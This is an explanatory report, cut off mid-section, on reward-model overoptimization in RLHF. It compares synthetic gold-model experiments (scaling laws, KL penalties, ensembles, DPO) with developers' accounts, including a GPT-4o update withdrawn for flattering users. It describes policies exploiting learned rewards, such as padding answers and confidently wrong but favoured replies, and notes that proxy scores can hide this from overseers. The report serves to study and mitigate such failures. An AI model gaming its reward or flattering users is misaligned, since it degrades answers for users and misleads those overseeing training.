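# Reward-model exploitation in RLHF: developers' reports compared with the predictions of synthetic experiments

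## How a language model is trained on a learned reward, and how it can exploit it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its responses. People compare pairs of responses, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which response they will pick. Developers then train the language model, called the policy, to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. OpenAI used the method in 2022 for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and Anthropic used it for its early assistants.

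The score is only a proxy for quality, so training can raise it without improving the responses. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Overoptimization is training past the point where more reward brings less true quality. Since 2022, researchers have measured it mostly in synthetic experiments, in which a large reward model replaces the human judges. Over the same period, companies that train models for the public have described their own training runs, but far less systematically. Comparing the two requires some familiarity with the training method, especially with where the score can diverge from quality.

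### From demonstrations to a reward model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the InstructGPT pipeline, which begins with supervised fine-tuning. Human labelers wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3, which had learned only to continue text, to imitate these answers.

Imitation is limited because good demonstrations are expensive, and for qualities such as tone or harmlessness there is often no single correct answer. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people find it much easier to compare two answers than to compose an ideal one. So the labelers, about 40 contractors, went on to rank the model's responses, ordering between four and nine for each of some 33,000 prompts. Each ranking therefore contains between six and 36 pairs of responses.

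The reward model learns from these pairs. It is itself a language model, with the final layer swapped for one that outputs a single number: the score r(x, y) of response y to prompt x. To connect scores with choices, researchers use the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose answer A scores 2.3 and answer B scores 1.3. The difference is 1, and 1/(1 + e^−1) is about 0.73, so the reward model predicts that a judge will pick A 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the judges' actual choices as probable as possible. The loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual choice. In this example, the loss is 0.31 if the judge picked A and 1.31 if the judge picked B, so an unexpected choice changes the model more than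 an expected one.

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score would not change any prediction, and a reward of 3 means nothing by itself. OpenAI set the zero point by shifting the scores so that the labelers' demonstrations averaged zero.

In a cross-validation test by Ouyang and colleagues, reward models predicted the choices of the labelers they had learned from with 72.4% accuracy, and the choices of other labelers with 69.6%. The labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so the reward models predicted a labeler's choice about as well as a second labeler would have. But these accuracies hold for responses like those in the comparisons, most of which came from the supervised model, and the next stage of training moves the policy away from such responses.

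Developers vary this procedure. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes Anthropic's version, in which crowdworkers talked with a model and chose between two responses at each step. Anthropic skipped the demonstrations and used context distillation, which trains a model to behave as though a fixed set of instructions always preceded the conversation. It calls its reward model a preference model. Liu and colleagues list more recent variations, including direct preference optimization, which fits the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model, and reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, which replaces the learned score with an automatic check of the answer.

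### Raising the score

The reinforcement learning stage needs prompts but no new human labels. The policy generates a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) raises the probability of responses that scored better than expected and lowers the probability of the others, while limiting how far any one update can move the policy. The cycle then repeats with another prompt. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier OpenAI project on summarizing Reddit posts, in which this cycle repeated a million times. The reward models' training dataset had about 65,000 human comparisons, so nearly all of the million scores went to summaries that no person had judged.

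PPO makes the policy more likely to produce whatever scored well. This improves the policy when a response scored well because it was good, but PPO reinforces a feature just as readily when the reward model misjudged it. This is how exploitation can arise, and the term does not imply that the policy intends it.

Best-of-n sampling is a much simpler way to raise the score and requires no further training. The developer draws n responses from the policy and keeps the one with the highest score. This takes n times as much computation for every answer, but it can still be competitive. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports that for WebGPT, a model that answered questions using a web browser, best-of-64 beat the version trained by reinforcement learning.

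### Measuring how far the policy has moved

Both methods raise the score by shifting the policy away from its starting point, and researchers measure the shift as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, here called KL distance. To compute it, take responses from the new policy, divide each one's probability under the new policy by its probability under the old, take the logarithm of the ratio, and average:

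KL(π ‖ π₀) = average over y from π of log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

The KL distance between identical policies is zero, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. If someone samples from the old policy and keeps only a class of responses that turns up 1% of the time, the resulting distribution is −log 0.01, or 4.6 nats, from the old policy. Ten nats corresponds to keeping about one response in 22,000. Many results in this field use the square root of the KL distance, written d.

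The distance also appears in the training objective. Developers usually subtract a KL penalty from the reward, so that PPO maximizes

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for it: the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps responses close to those the reward model saw in training. Ouyang and colleagues state outright that they added theirs to mitigate overoptimization. In the summarization project β was 0.05 and the larger of the two final policies ended 14 nats from its start, so the penalty took off 0.7 points of reward on average.

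Is that a strong restraint? The objective has an exact solution, which Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, write as

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β)

In the exact solution with β = 0.05, one extra point of reward multiplies a response's relative probability by e^20, or about 485 million. PPO only approximates this solution, but a penalty that small can probably do little to suppress an answer that the reward model overrates by a whole point, if training ever samples it.

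For best-of-n there is a formula, which Stiennon and colleagues used and later work took over:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The derivation starts by ranking each possible response from 0 to 1 by score, so that a single sample's rank u is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range. The rank of the best of n samples then has density n·u^(n−1), and the KL distance is the average of log(n·u^(n−1)), which is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. Since the average of log u is −1/n, the distance is log n − (n − 1)/n. This is 1.4 nats for n = 10 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. The distance grows slowly with n, and OpenAI puts the n needed for 10 nats at around 60,000.

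The formula is an upper bound, although much of the literature has treated it as exact. Beirami and colleagues show this with a model that can give only two answers, each with probability one half. The true distance for this model never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, but the formula's value grows without limit as n increases. The derivation assumes in effect that no response appears twice among the n samples. The formula is therefore close for long free-form answers, which rarely repeat, but can be badly off for one-word answers.

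### Reward-model error and label–intent mismatch

In *Lecture 9* of his course on RLHF, Lambert distinguishes overoptimization from overfitting, which it resembles. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but worse on new ones, by the same measure. When a policy is overoptimized, it earns more reward even on new prompts, but the reward stops tracking what users want.

The learned reward can stop tracking the quality of an answer at two points. In an invented example, someone asks whether boiling tap water removes lead. One short answer says that lead does not boil away and that evaporation leaves it slightly more concentrated, and recommends a filter certified for lead. The other is a warm, tidy list of six bullet points claiming that ten minutes at a rolling boil removes germs, chlorine and heavy metals.

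Suppose the judge knows some chemistry and would prefer the short answer. The reward model was trained on comparisons that longer, well-organized answers usually won, and it scores the long answer one point higher. It therefore predicts a 73% chance that the judge will pick the long answer. This gap between the reward model and the judge is called reward-model error, and more comparisons of the right sort would shrink it.

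Now suppose that the judge is a contractor who has only a minute and knows no chemistry, and who marks the long answer as better. The reward model predicts this label correctly, but the person who asked still ends up drinking lead. This is label–intent mismatch, a gap between what judges mark as better and what people want on reflection. More comparisons from the same judge would only increase the reward model's confidence in the wrong answer. Anyone who tracked the run by asking that judge to compare old and new responses would see steady improvement.

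Early projects already showed that labels can differ from what researchers want. Stiennon and colleagues describe a previous summarization project in which labelers favoured summaries copied from the source text, so they rated the resulting model's summaries highly even though the researchers thought them poor. In their own project, Stiennon and colleagues gave labelers detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room and monitored the labels continuously. On a subset of comparisons, the labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. This approach works when researchers can say what a good summary is. InstructGPT's labelers had a harder task because they judged answers to prompts that other people had written, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a labeler may interpret a prompt differently from its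 author.

### Why a model came to stand in for the judges

To see overoptimization happen, a developer would have to measure true quality at many points along a training run. Training produces reward scores automatically, but measuring true quality requires human judgments. The training set for the summarization project alone took thousands of labeler hours. Estimating a win rate near 50% to within two percentage points takes about 2,400 comparisons, so ten checkpoints of one run take about 24,000, and a study of five reward models takes about 120,000. The comparisons are also hard. Agreement in the summarization project fell to about 65% when both summaries came from the same trained policy, and summaries from neighbouring checkpoints are presumably almost as similar.

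A cheaper check, which Bai and colleagues used, is to score the policy with a second reward model trained on held-out comparisons. This can reveal errors specific to the reward model used to train the policy, but not errors that both models share. It also can't detect label–intent mismatch at all, because the same crowdworkers supplied both sets of labels.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the cost of human labeling by replacing the people with a large reward model from the InstructGPT project, whose scores they treated as the truth. This "gold" model labeled the comparisons, smaller reward models learned from its labels, and the policy trained on the smaller models' scores, the proxy reward. The researchers could then compute the gold reward at any point in any run, so they could fit curves to the rise and fall of quality.

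The design measures only reward-model error, not label–intent mismatch, because the same model supplies the labels and defines the true reward. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work. They add that even the results on reward-model error might not transfer to real settings, for instance because reward models correlate substantially with one another. A human judge, unlike the synthetic one, shares no architecture with the reward model trained on their labels.

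This report compares such experiments with three kinds of developers' reports: technical papers on models meant for users, such as the InstructGPT paper and Anthropic's; system cards, which companies publish with a new model to describe its testing and risks; and incident accounts, in which a company explains a failure, as OpenAI did in May 2025 after withdrawing a GPT-4o update that flattered its users.

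## The original synthetic experiment and what it predicts

In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, the gold model had 6 billion parameters and the proxy reward models had between 3 million and 3 billion. The policies were GPT-3 models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, fine-tuned on InstructGPT's demonstrations. The policy generated pairs of responses to the same prompts, and the gold model labeled 100,000 pairs. The researchers trained the proxies on 90,000 of these labeled pairs and kept the rest for testing.

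The response with the higher gold score always won, so the labels contained no noise. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a response that scores one point higher still loses 27% of the time. Gao and colleagues tried sampling labels with these probabilities but saw noisier results. Always choosing the higher-scoring response makes the synthetic judge far more consistent than InstructGPT's human labelers.

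The initial policy's average score is the zero point, so a negative gold reward means the policy has become worse than at the start. One unit of gold reward is one standard deviation of the gold scores.

The researchers raised the proxy score with PPO and with best-of-n sampling. They ran PPO without a KL penalty, except in one experiment on the penalty itself. They tested best-of-n up to n = 60,000 and used one large set of samples to calculate the results for every n. For example, four samples form six pairs. The sample with the highest proxy score is the best in three of those pairs, the second-highest in two, the third-highest in one and the lowest in none. The expected gold reward of best-of-2 is therefore an average of the four gold scores with weights 3/6, 2/6, 1/6 and 0. In general, among N samples, the one ranked i from the bottom is the best of n with probability C(i − 1, n − 1)/C(N,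 n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

Gao and colleagues give one example prompt, the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The policy had 1.2 billion parameters and the proxy had 12 million. The table paraphrases the answer the proxy scored highest at each n.

| n | Winning answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
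| 3 | A pipe that has trouble staying full | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole in rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy score of the winning answer never falls as the pool of samples grows, because the earlier winner is still in the pool. On a single prompt, the gold score varies irregularly as the winner changes, here from the sponge answer at n = 10 to a tornado answer by n = 100. The average over many prompts follows a smooth curve.

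### Two curves and their peaks

With both methods, the average gold reward rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues fitted a different formula to each:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gold reward and d is the square root of the KL distance. The constants α and β depend on the method and the proxy. Roughly, α sets how steeply the gold reward rises and β sets how strongly the curve bends down. This β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty, which researchers also write as β.

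The best-of-n curve is a parabola, αd − βd². Its slope is α − 2βd, which reaches zero at d = α/(2β), and putting that distance back into the formula gives a peak height of α²/(4β). At twice the peak distance the gold reward is back at zero, and beyond that the policy is worse than the one it started from. (The caption to the paper's chart of predicted maximum scores gives α/(2β) as the maximum, but that is where the peak lies, not how high it is.)

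With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold reward peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5 (6.25 nats). Best-of-n reaches this distance at about n = 1,400. The gold reward returns to zero at d = 5 (25 nats), which would take about 200 billion samples per prompt. With constants like these, a developer who uses best-of-n might see quality level off and dip slightly but could never draw enough samples to see it collapse.

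For reinforcement learning, the slope of the curve is α − β − β log d. It reaches zero when log d = α/β − 1, so the peak is at

d = e^(α/β − 1)

and its height is β times that distance. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.3, the peak is at d = 10.3, or about 106 nats, and the gold reward there is 3.1. The decline is gentler than in best-of-n. The gold reward returns to zero at e times the peak distance, here d = 28, whereas the parabola gets there at twice the peak distance.

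The location of this peak depends exponentially on α/β, so it is very sensitive to β. Raising β by 10%, from 0.3 to 0.33, moves the peak from d = 10.3 to 7.6, or from 106 nats to 58. The same increase in the best-of-n example moves the peak only from 2.5 to about 2.3. A small error in a fitted β could therefore lead to a badly wrong estimate of when to stop a reinforcement learning run. OpenAI reported that in settings such as summarization it typically reached about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. With α = 1, a peak at 10 nats would require a β of about 0.46.

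The evidence is better for the best-of-n formula than for the reinforcement learning one. Gao and colleagues chose the parabola for best-of-n when they had data only up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats. It then correctly predicted the results of extending the experiment to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, though this was a fairly narrow range, from d = 2.4 to 3.2. In the version published in 2023, they add that they chose the reinforcement learning formula after seeing all the data. They could still fit its constants to the early part of each run and check the rest, but they had already picked a shape that suited the whole.

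The reinforcement learning formula also has a known defect, which is that its slope becomes infinite as d approaches zero. This would mean an unlimited rate of improvement at the very start of training, and Gao and colleagues say the formula probably fails there. They tried d(α − β log(1 + d)), which has a finite slope at zero, but it extrapolated substantially worse. They also tried a power law, d(α − βd^γ), with an extra constant γ. The best fits had a small γ, which makes the power law nearly the same as the logarithmic formula, because d^γ is then close to 1 + γ log d.

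The experiment produced no comparably good formula for the proxy reward. The proxy reward eventually grew roughly in proportion to d, as Anthropic had found in its own runs, but a straight line still fitted it poorly. The experiment therefore predicts the gold reward better than the proxy reward, although developers can see only the proxy.

The two curves and the experiments around them yield seven predictions that other training runs can test:

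1. Gold reward rises with distance from the starting policy and then falls, while proxy reward keeps rising.
2. Gold reward follows d(α − βd) under best-of-n and d(α − β log d) under reinforcement learning.
3. Larger reward models and more comparisons raise the peak and soften the fall.
4. Larger policies gain less from a given reward model but do not overoptimize more.
5. A KL penalty affects gold reward in the same way as stopping the run early.
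6. Reinforcement learning needs more KL distance than best-of-n, both to improve the policy and to overoptimize it.
7. Dividing a run into k rounds, with a freshly trained reward model for each, adds βd log k to the gold reward.

Gao and colleagues ran experiments on the first six predictions. They derived the one about retraining from the reinforcement learning formula and did not test it.

### Larger reward models and more data

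Gao and colleagues isolated the effect of reward-model size by holding the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and the data at 90,000 comparisons. Under best-of-n, both constants changed smoothly, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the reward model's parameter count. Under reinforcement learning, a single value of α worked for every proxy, while β fell as the proxies grew. In the invented example, lowering β from 0.3 to 0.25 would move the peak from d = 10.3 to 20 and raise the gold reward there from 3.1 to 5.0.

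With smooth trends, a developer could in principle measure overoptimization with several small reward models and extrapolate to a large one. But the trends did not hold for two proxies with fewer than 3 million parameters, which had barely learned to predict the gold model's choices, so the researchers excluded them.

More comparisons also helped, but only above a threshold of about 2,000. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance, and optimizing against them yielded little gold reward. After one pass over 2,000 comparisons, the average loss across sizes was 0.686, compared with 0.693 (log 2) for guessing. Three more passes over the same data lowered it only to 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655. The gold scores followed the same pattern, which suggests that the reward models needed new examples, not just more training steps.

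Above the threshold, larger reward models generally improved faster with more data. Surprisingly, they did not need much less data to reach the threshold. Gao and colleagues noted that this second result contradicted some of OpenAI's other internal findings and could be an artifact of their set-up.

They also asked whether a developer could predict a reward model's robustness from its loss on held-out comparisons alone, regardless of the model's size and the amount of training data. They found weak evidence that this works. If it does, it would be an easy check, since a developer can measure the loss before training any policy.

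In the 2022 experiment, α and β followed clean trends with reward-model size but not with the amount of data, so the experiment gave no formula for how many comparisons a given amount of optimization requires. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one, in which the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of the KL distance and the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

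### Larger policies and the KL penalty

Gao and colleagues tested whether a more capable policy finds a reward model's errors sooner by training the 1.2-billion and 6-billion-parameter policies against the same 12-million-parameter proxy. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from training, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL distance for both. The gap between proxy and gold reward, which measures how far the policy has exploited the proxy, was also nearly the same. They got similar results with a 3-billion-parameter proxy.

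Gao and colleagues offer a tentative explanation, based on other researchers' finding that RLHF with a KL penalty amounts to Bayesian inference, with the initial policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence. A larger policy would then have a better prior, meaning a better model of how people write good answers, but the evidence would not shift it any further. However, the experiment tested only two policy sizes, both tiny by the standards of 2026. Of the seven predictions, this one requires the longest extrapolation to the models that companies now train.

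The results cast doubt on using a KL penalty to prevent overoptimization. Gao and colleagues trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy of the same size, with penalties of several strengths. At any given KL distance, the gold reward was the same whatever the penalty. A strong penalty made the run settle at a certain distance, but stopping an unpenalized run at that distance would have given the same gold reward.

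At the same distance, penalized runs earned more proxy reward than unpenalized runs, with no measurable improvement in gold reward, so the gap between the two rewards was wider. A developer who sees only the proxy reward would think a penalized run was better than an unpenalized one of equal quality.

Gao and colleagues had seen some evidence that this finding is particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings of the training algorithm. PPO's built-in limit on each update also slowed the growth of the KL distance, and it seemed to produce less overoptimization than an explicit penalty did, though Gao and colleagues did not know why.

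### KL distance under the two methods

Best-of-n stays close to the starting policy because every answer is a sample from that policy, and its KL distance grows only with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each update builds on the last, and in the runs without a penalty the KL distance grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

Much of this extra distance does not affect the reward, because a policy can change its wording in ways that add to the KL distance without changing either the proxy or the gold score. A small, well-aimed change could also alter a policy's behaviour a great deal while adding little distance. As OpenAI put it, "not all nats are equal." Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL distance to compare how hard two different methods have optimized. At 10 nats, a best-of-n policy may be well past its peak while a reinforcement learning policy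 is still improving.

Reinforcement learning and best-of-n look more alike when plotted against proxy reward than against KL distance. Reinforcement learning at first shows a larger gap between proxy and gold reward, so it needs a higher proxy reward to match best-of-n, but it later reaches a higher peak gold reward. Proxy reward therefore seems to be the better common scale for most purposes, although even that comparison would be difficult between reward models with different calibration.

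### The gain from retraining

Retraining the reward model on the latest policy's responses should help because it brings the comparisons up to date with what the policy now writes. Gao and colleagues estimated how much from their formula. Suppose that a developer covers a total distance d in k rounds of d/k each and trains a new reward model before every round. If each round follows the reinforcement learning curve from its beginning, one round adds

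(d/k) · (α − β log(d/k))

to the gold reward. There are k rounds, and log(d/k) is log d − log k, so the total is

d(α − β log d + β log k)

The result exceeds the gold reward of a single run over the same distance by βd log k.

The derivation assumes that the constants α and β are the same in every round, which means that each new reward model is as good a guide to the latest policy as the first one was to the initial policy. It also assumes that distances measured in d add up, so that k rounds of d/k move the policy a total distance of d. This second assumption would fail if each round moved the policy in an unrelated direction. The KL distances would then add instead, much as squared lengths do for perpendicular steps, and the policy would end only d/√k from where it started. Gao and colleagues base the second assumption on their runs, in which KL distance grew with the square of the number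 of steps, so d grew in proportion to the steps.

The predicted gains are large. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.3, a single run reaches its peak reward of 3.1 at d = 10.3. Four rounds over the same total distance would reach 7.4. If each round ran to its own peak, four rounds would cover four times the distance and reach four times the reward, about 12.4.

Such numbers are hard to believe as k grows, and Gao and colleagues say that the result can hold only up to some maximum number of rounds. More rounds mean shorter ones, so more of the optimisation happens near d = 0, where the formula is steepest and where Gao and colleagues distrust it. Under the alternative formula that they rejected, d(α − β log(1 + d)), the total would level off at αd as k grew. The data that favoured the formula they chose came from long runs, so it is still unclear how very short ones behave. *Reward Model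 Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) has since simulated repeated rounds with a gold model.

Retraining also leaves α unchanged, so in this model it removes only the part of the loss that β describes. The meaning of each part depends on why the gold reward is lower than the proxy reward.

### Goodhart effects behind α and β

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which optimizing a proxy can break its relationship with the goal. In the simplest, regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals the goal plus random noise. The cases with the highest proxy values then tend to have both a high true value and positive noise, so the proxy overstates how good they are. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable because selecting on any inexact measure also selects for its error.

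Gao and colleagues work out its size for a gold reward X and an independent error Z, both with normal distributions and an average of zero. Among responses with proxy score s, the expected gold reward is

s · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

In a hypothetical case where the error has a third of the variance of the gold reward, three quarters of any proxy gain is real, so a response with a proxy score of 2 has an expected gold reward of 1.5. This fraction is the same at every proxy score, so this kind of noise makes the gold reward rise more slowly than the proxy but never makes it fall.

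The fall must therefore have another cause, which Gao and colleagues expect is mostly extremal Goodhart. In extremal Goodhart, the proxy tracks the goal over the ordinary range of cases, but optimization moves outside that range. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a gauge that reads wind speed correctly until the wind is stronger than the gauge can withstand. A reward model is in a similar position when the policy starts to produce responses unlike those in the training comparisons, such as answers much longer than any in that data.

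Since the proxy reward grows roughly in proportion to d, Gao and colleagues take the difference between its slope and α as the amount of regressional Goodhart. They attribute β mostly to extremal Goodhart, and interpret its decline in larger reward models as greater robustness to unfamiliar responses. Retraining would make those responses familiar, which would reduce the extremal part but leave the regressional part.

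The reading is plausible for best-of-n, where α is the initial slope of the curve, but less so for reinforcement learning. There, α is the gold reward at d = 1, and the policy that falls at d = 1 depends on the unit of KL distance. With α = 1 and β = 0.3, measuring in bits instead of nats would make α about 5.5% larger relative to the slope of the proxy reward, without any change in the policy. Gao and colleagues also found that under reinforcement learning, α was the same for reward models of every size. Larger reward models presumably contain less noise, so on this reading α should have risen with size.

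The inference to extremal Goodhart isn't conclusive either. The formula for noise assumes that the gold reward is normally distributed and that the error is either normal or confined to a very small range. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that errors with some other distribution could also make the gold reward fall. Rare but enormous errors are an obvious candidate, because strong selection on the proxy would then select almost entirely for error.

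In Manheim and Garrabrant's scheme, causal Goodhart occurs when someone acts on a feature that correlates with the goal but does not cause it. Informative answers tend to be both better and longer, so a reward model may learn to reward length, and the policy may then add length without adding information. Gao and colleagues expect this to look like regressional Goodhart in their curves, so the fits cannot separate the two. The difference affects the choice of remedy, because a developer can correct for length but not for random noise. The fourth variety, adversarial Goodhart, involves an agent that manipulates the measure for its own ends.

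### Limits of the experiment

The experiment leaves out label–intent mismatch, and the riddle about holes shows how the gold model's scores can be wrong. The gold model gave the pothole 0.55 and the sponge 0.48, so by the experiment's measure the pothole was the best answer, and a policy that learned to give that answer would have improved. Most people would presumably have preferred the sponge. If the proxy had made the same mistake, the experiment would have counted the proxy as accurate.

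The proxy and gold models are likely to share mistakes because reward models correlate with one another. In the published version, Gao and colleagues add that their method can give only a lower bound on overoptimization. They expect the underestimate to grow as the proxy approaches the gold model in size, and their largest proxy was half the gold model's size. This weakens the prediction that the gold score falls less when the reward model is larger. Some of that improvement may come from robustness, but some may arise because a larger proxy resembles the gold model more closely. A company whose reward model learns from people would not get the second benefit.

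The experiments also covered a narrow range of conditions. The researchers fitted all their curves to results from InstructGPT's prompts, although they saw similar-looking curves in WebGPT. They mostly used default settings for PPO and say that other settings might produce different trends. A developer whose results don't match the curves could therefore attribute the difference to its hyperparameters, which makes the exact formulas harder to refute than the general claim that quality rises and then falls.

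Gao and colleagues did not expect their policies to be capable of adversarial Goodhart. They thought it entirely plausible that later systems would be, perhaps after an abrupt change in behaviour that a smooth curve would not predict, and they advised caution in extrapolating their results to such systems.

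## Later synthetic experiments and what they confirm or revise

Gao and colleagues worked with one family of models, one main set of prompts and a judge that never mislabeled a pair. Other researchers have since changed the models, the judge, the labels and the training algorithm. A prediction that fails when one of these changes in a synthetic testbed is a poor standard for judging a company's training run.

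### Noisy labels and ensembles of reward models

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the experiment with public models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, the proxies had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion, and the policy had 1.4 billion. Gold reward again rose and then fell. The researchers then flipped 25% of the labels, roughly the rate at which human annotators disagree.

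Random flips are a mild form of error. When a quarter of the labels are reversed, the best possible prediction for any pair is a 75% chance that the label favors the better response, however far apart their gold scores are. The labels no longer carry information about the size of the gap, but with enough data a reward model can still learn which response is better. Human errors are often biased, for instance toward longer answers, and more data does not remove this bias. Random label noise therefore makes reward-model error more realistic but does not introduce label–intent mismatch.

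The study mainly tested ensembles. Coste and colleagues trained five proxies on identical data, varying only the random starting values of the final layer and the order of the examples. They combined the five scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. In a hypothetical example, four proxies score a response at 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0, and the fifth overrates it at 3.0. The mean is 1.4, the lowest score is 0.9, and the mean minus half the variance is 1.08. If all five proxies score another response at 1.2, the mean favours the overrated response, while the other two rules favour the one on which the proxies agree.

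Neither of the two conservative rules showed any overoptimization under best-of-n, up to n = 12,500, or 8.4 nats. Their final gold reward was up to about 30% higher than with a single proxy when the labels were clean, and up to about 75% higher when they were noisy. Optimizing the mean still led to overoptimization with noisy labels.

PPO was harder to control. The conservative ensembles reduced the fall in gold reward but did not eliminate it until Coste and colleagues added a KL penalty of 0.01, which did not noticeably reduce performance. With a single proxy, preventing the fall took a penalty of 0.2, which considerably limited the gain in gold reward. This is consistent with Gao and colleagues' finding that a penalty acts like early stopping, because a strong penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point, where it has gained little. It is not a direct test, though, because the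 experiment compared final rewards rather than rewards at equal distances from the starting point.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion two months later. They trained reward models of 220 million to 3 billion parameters on human comparisons of summaries and assistant answers, and on human labels of whether one text follows from another. They optimized against these models with best-of-n, up to n = 64, and with PPO. They judged the results with a larger reward model trained on the same data, and with PaLM 2, a general-purpose Google model not trained on that data.

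Eisenstein and colleagues compared two kinds of reward-model ensemble. The five members of the first kind shared their pretraining and differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning, much as in the ensembles of Coste and colleagues, while the members of the second kind were each pretrained separately. Both kinds beat a single reward model, and the separately pretrained ensembles did better because their members' errors were less alike. But some errors appeared in every member, and no way of combining the scores can correct those. Policies trained for factual consistency wrote summaries that were too short, policies trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, and assistants overused formulaic answer formats.

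Taking the lowest score can also mislead, because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the differences between scores. Two equally accurate models may therefore put their zero points in different places, and the lowest score may then depend more on the zero points than on the response. Eisenstein and colleagues added a small term to the training loss that pulls the two scores in each pair toward a sum of zero, but they still found the minimum worse than other rules such as the median.

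A more recent result is less favorable to taking the minimum score. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained policies on the lower of two scores from reward models with different pretraining. Judges preferred the trained policy's answers to those of the starting policy 61.4% of the time, compared with 66.6% for training on one reward model alone. Two members may be too few, since Coste and colleagues found a noticeable improvement between three and four. Most later work has tried to reduce the computing resources that ensembles need. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists variants in which the members share a backbone, differ only in small add-on weight matrices, or merge into one model by averaging their weights. If shared pretraining makes the members' errors more alike, these variants are presumably less robust.

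### The shape of the curve

The rise and fall does not require a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied direct preference optimization (DPO) and two related methods. DPO starts from the exact solution to the penalized objective. Solving it for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + a term that depends only on the prompt

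So every policy implies a reward. The prompt term cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared, and the policy can learn directly from human choices by minimizing

−log σ(β log [π(y_w|x) / π₀(y_w|x)] − β log [π(y_l|x) / π₀(y_l|x)])

Here y_w is the response the judge chose, y_l is the one the judge rejected, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), as in the Bradley–Terry formula.

Rafailov and colleagues trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summarization comparisons, using seven values of β. GPT-4 judged each model's summaries against those in the dataset. For all three methods, the win rate rose with KL distance and then fell. When the constraint was loose, the best results often came within the first quarter of a single pass over the data. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline, so length was not the only feature the policies exploited.

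The reinforcement learning formula, d(α − β log d), fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL distance. But a quadratic in d, which Gao and colleagues had used for best-of-n, fitted about equally well. The experiment therefore supports the prediction that quality rises and then falls as d increases, but it gives no reason to prefer the logarithmic formula to the quadratic in d. Win rates are also a crude measure for this purpose because they cannot exceed 100%, whereas a gold reward has no upper limit.

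The 1-billion-parameter model overoptimized almost immediately, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to overoptimize. This does not necessarily contradict the prediction that policy size makes no difference to overoptimization, because in DPO one network is both the policy and the implied reward model. The larger model may have had the advantage that Gao and colleagues attributed to larger reward models.

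The gold reward fell much less in the experiments by Wang and colleagues. The policies and proxy reward models had between 1 and 2 billion parameters and came from three families, Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and OLMo 2. The gold reward was the average score of two 8-billion-parameter reward models. The researchers used best-of-n up to n = 256 and RLOO, a simpler relative of PPO, with a KL penalty of 0.005. Under RLOO, the proxy reward kept rising while the gold reward levelled off, ending at most 0.10 standard deviations below its peak.

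Wang and colleagues borrow the economists' term "rent" for proxy reward that gold reward does not back. With both rewards on a common scale, they measure the unbacked share of the gain as

1 − (gain in gold reward) / (gain in proxy reward)

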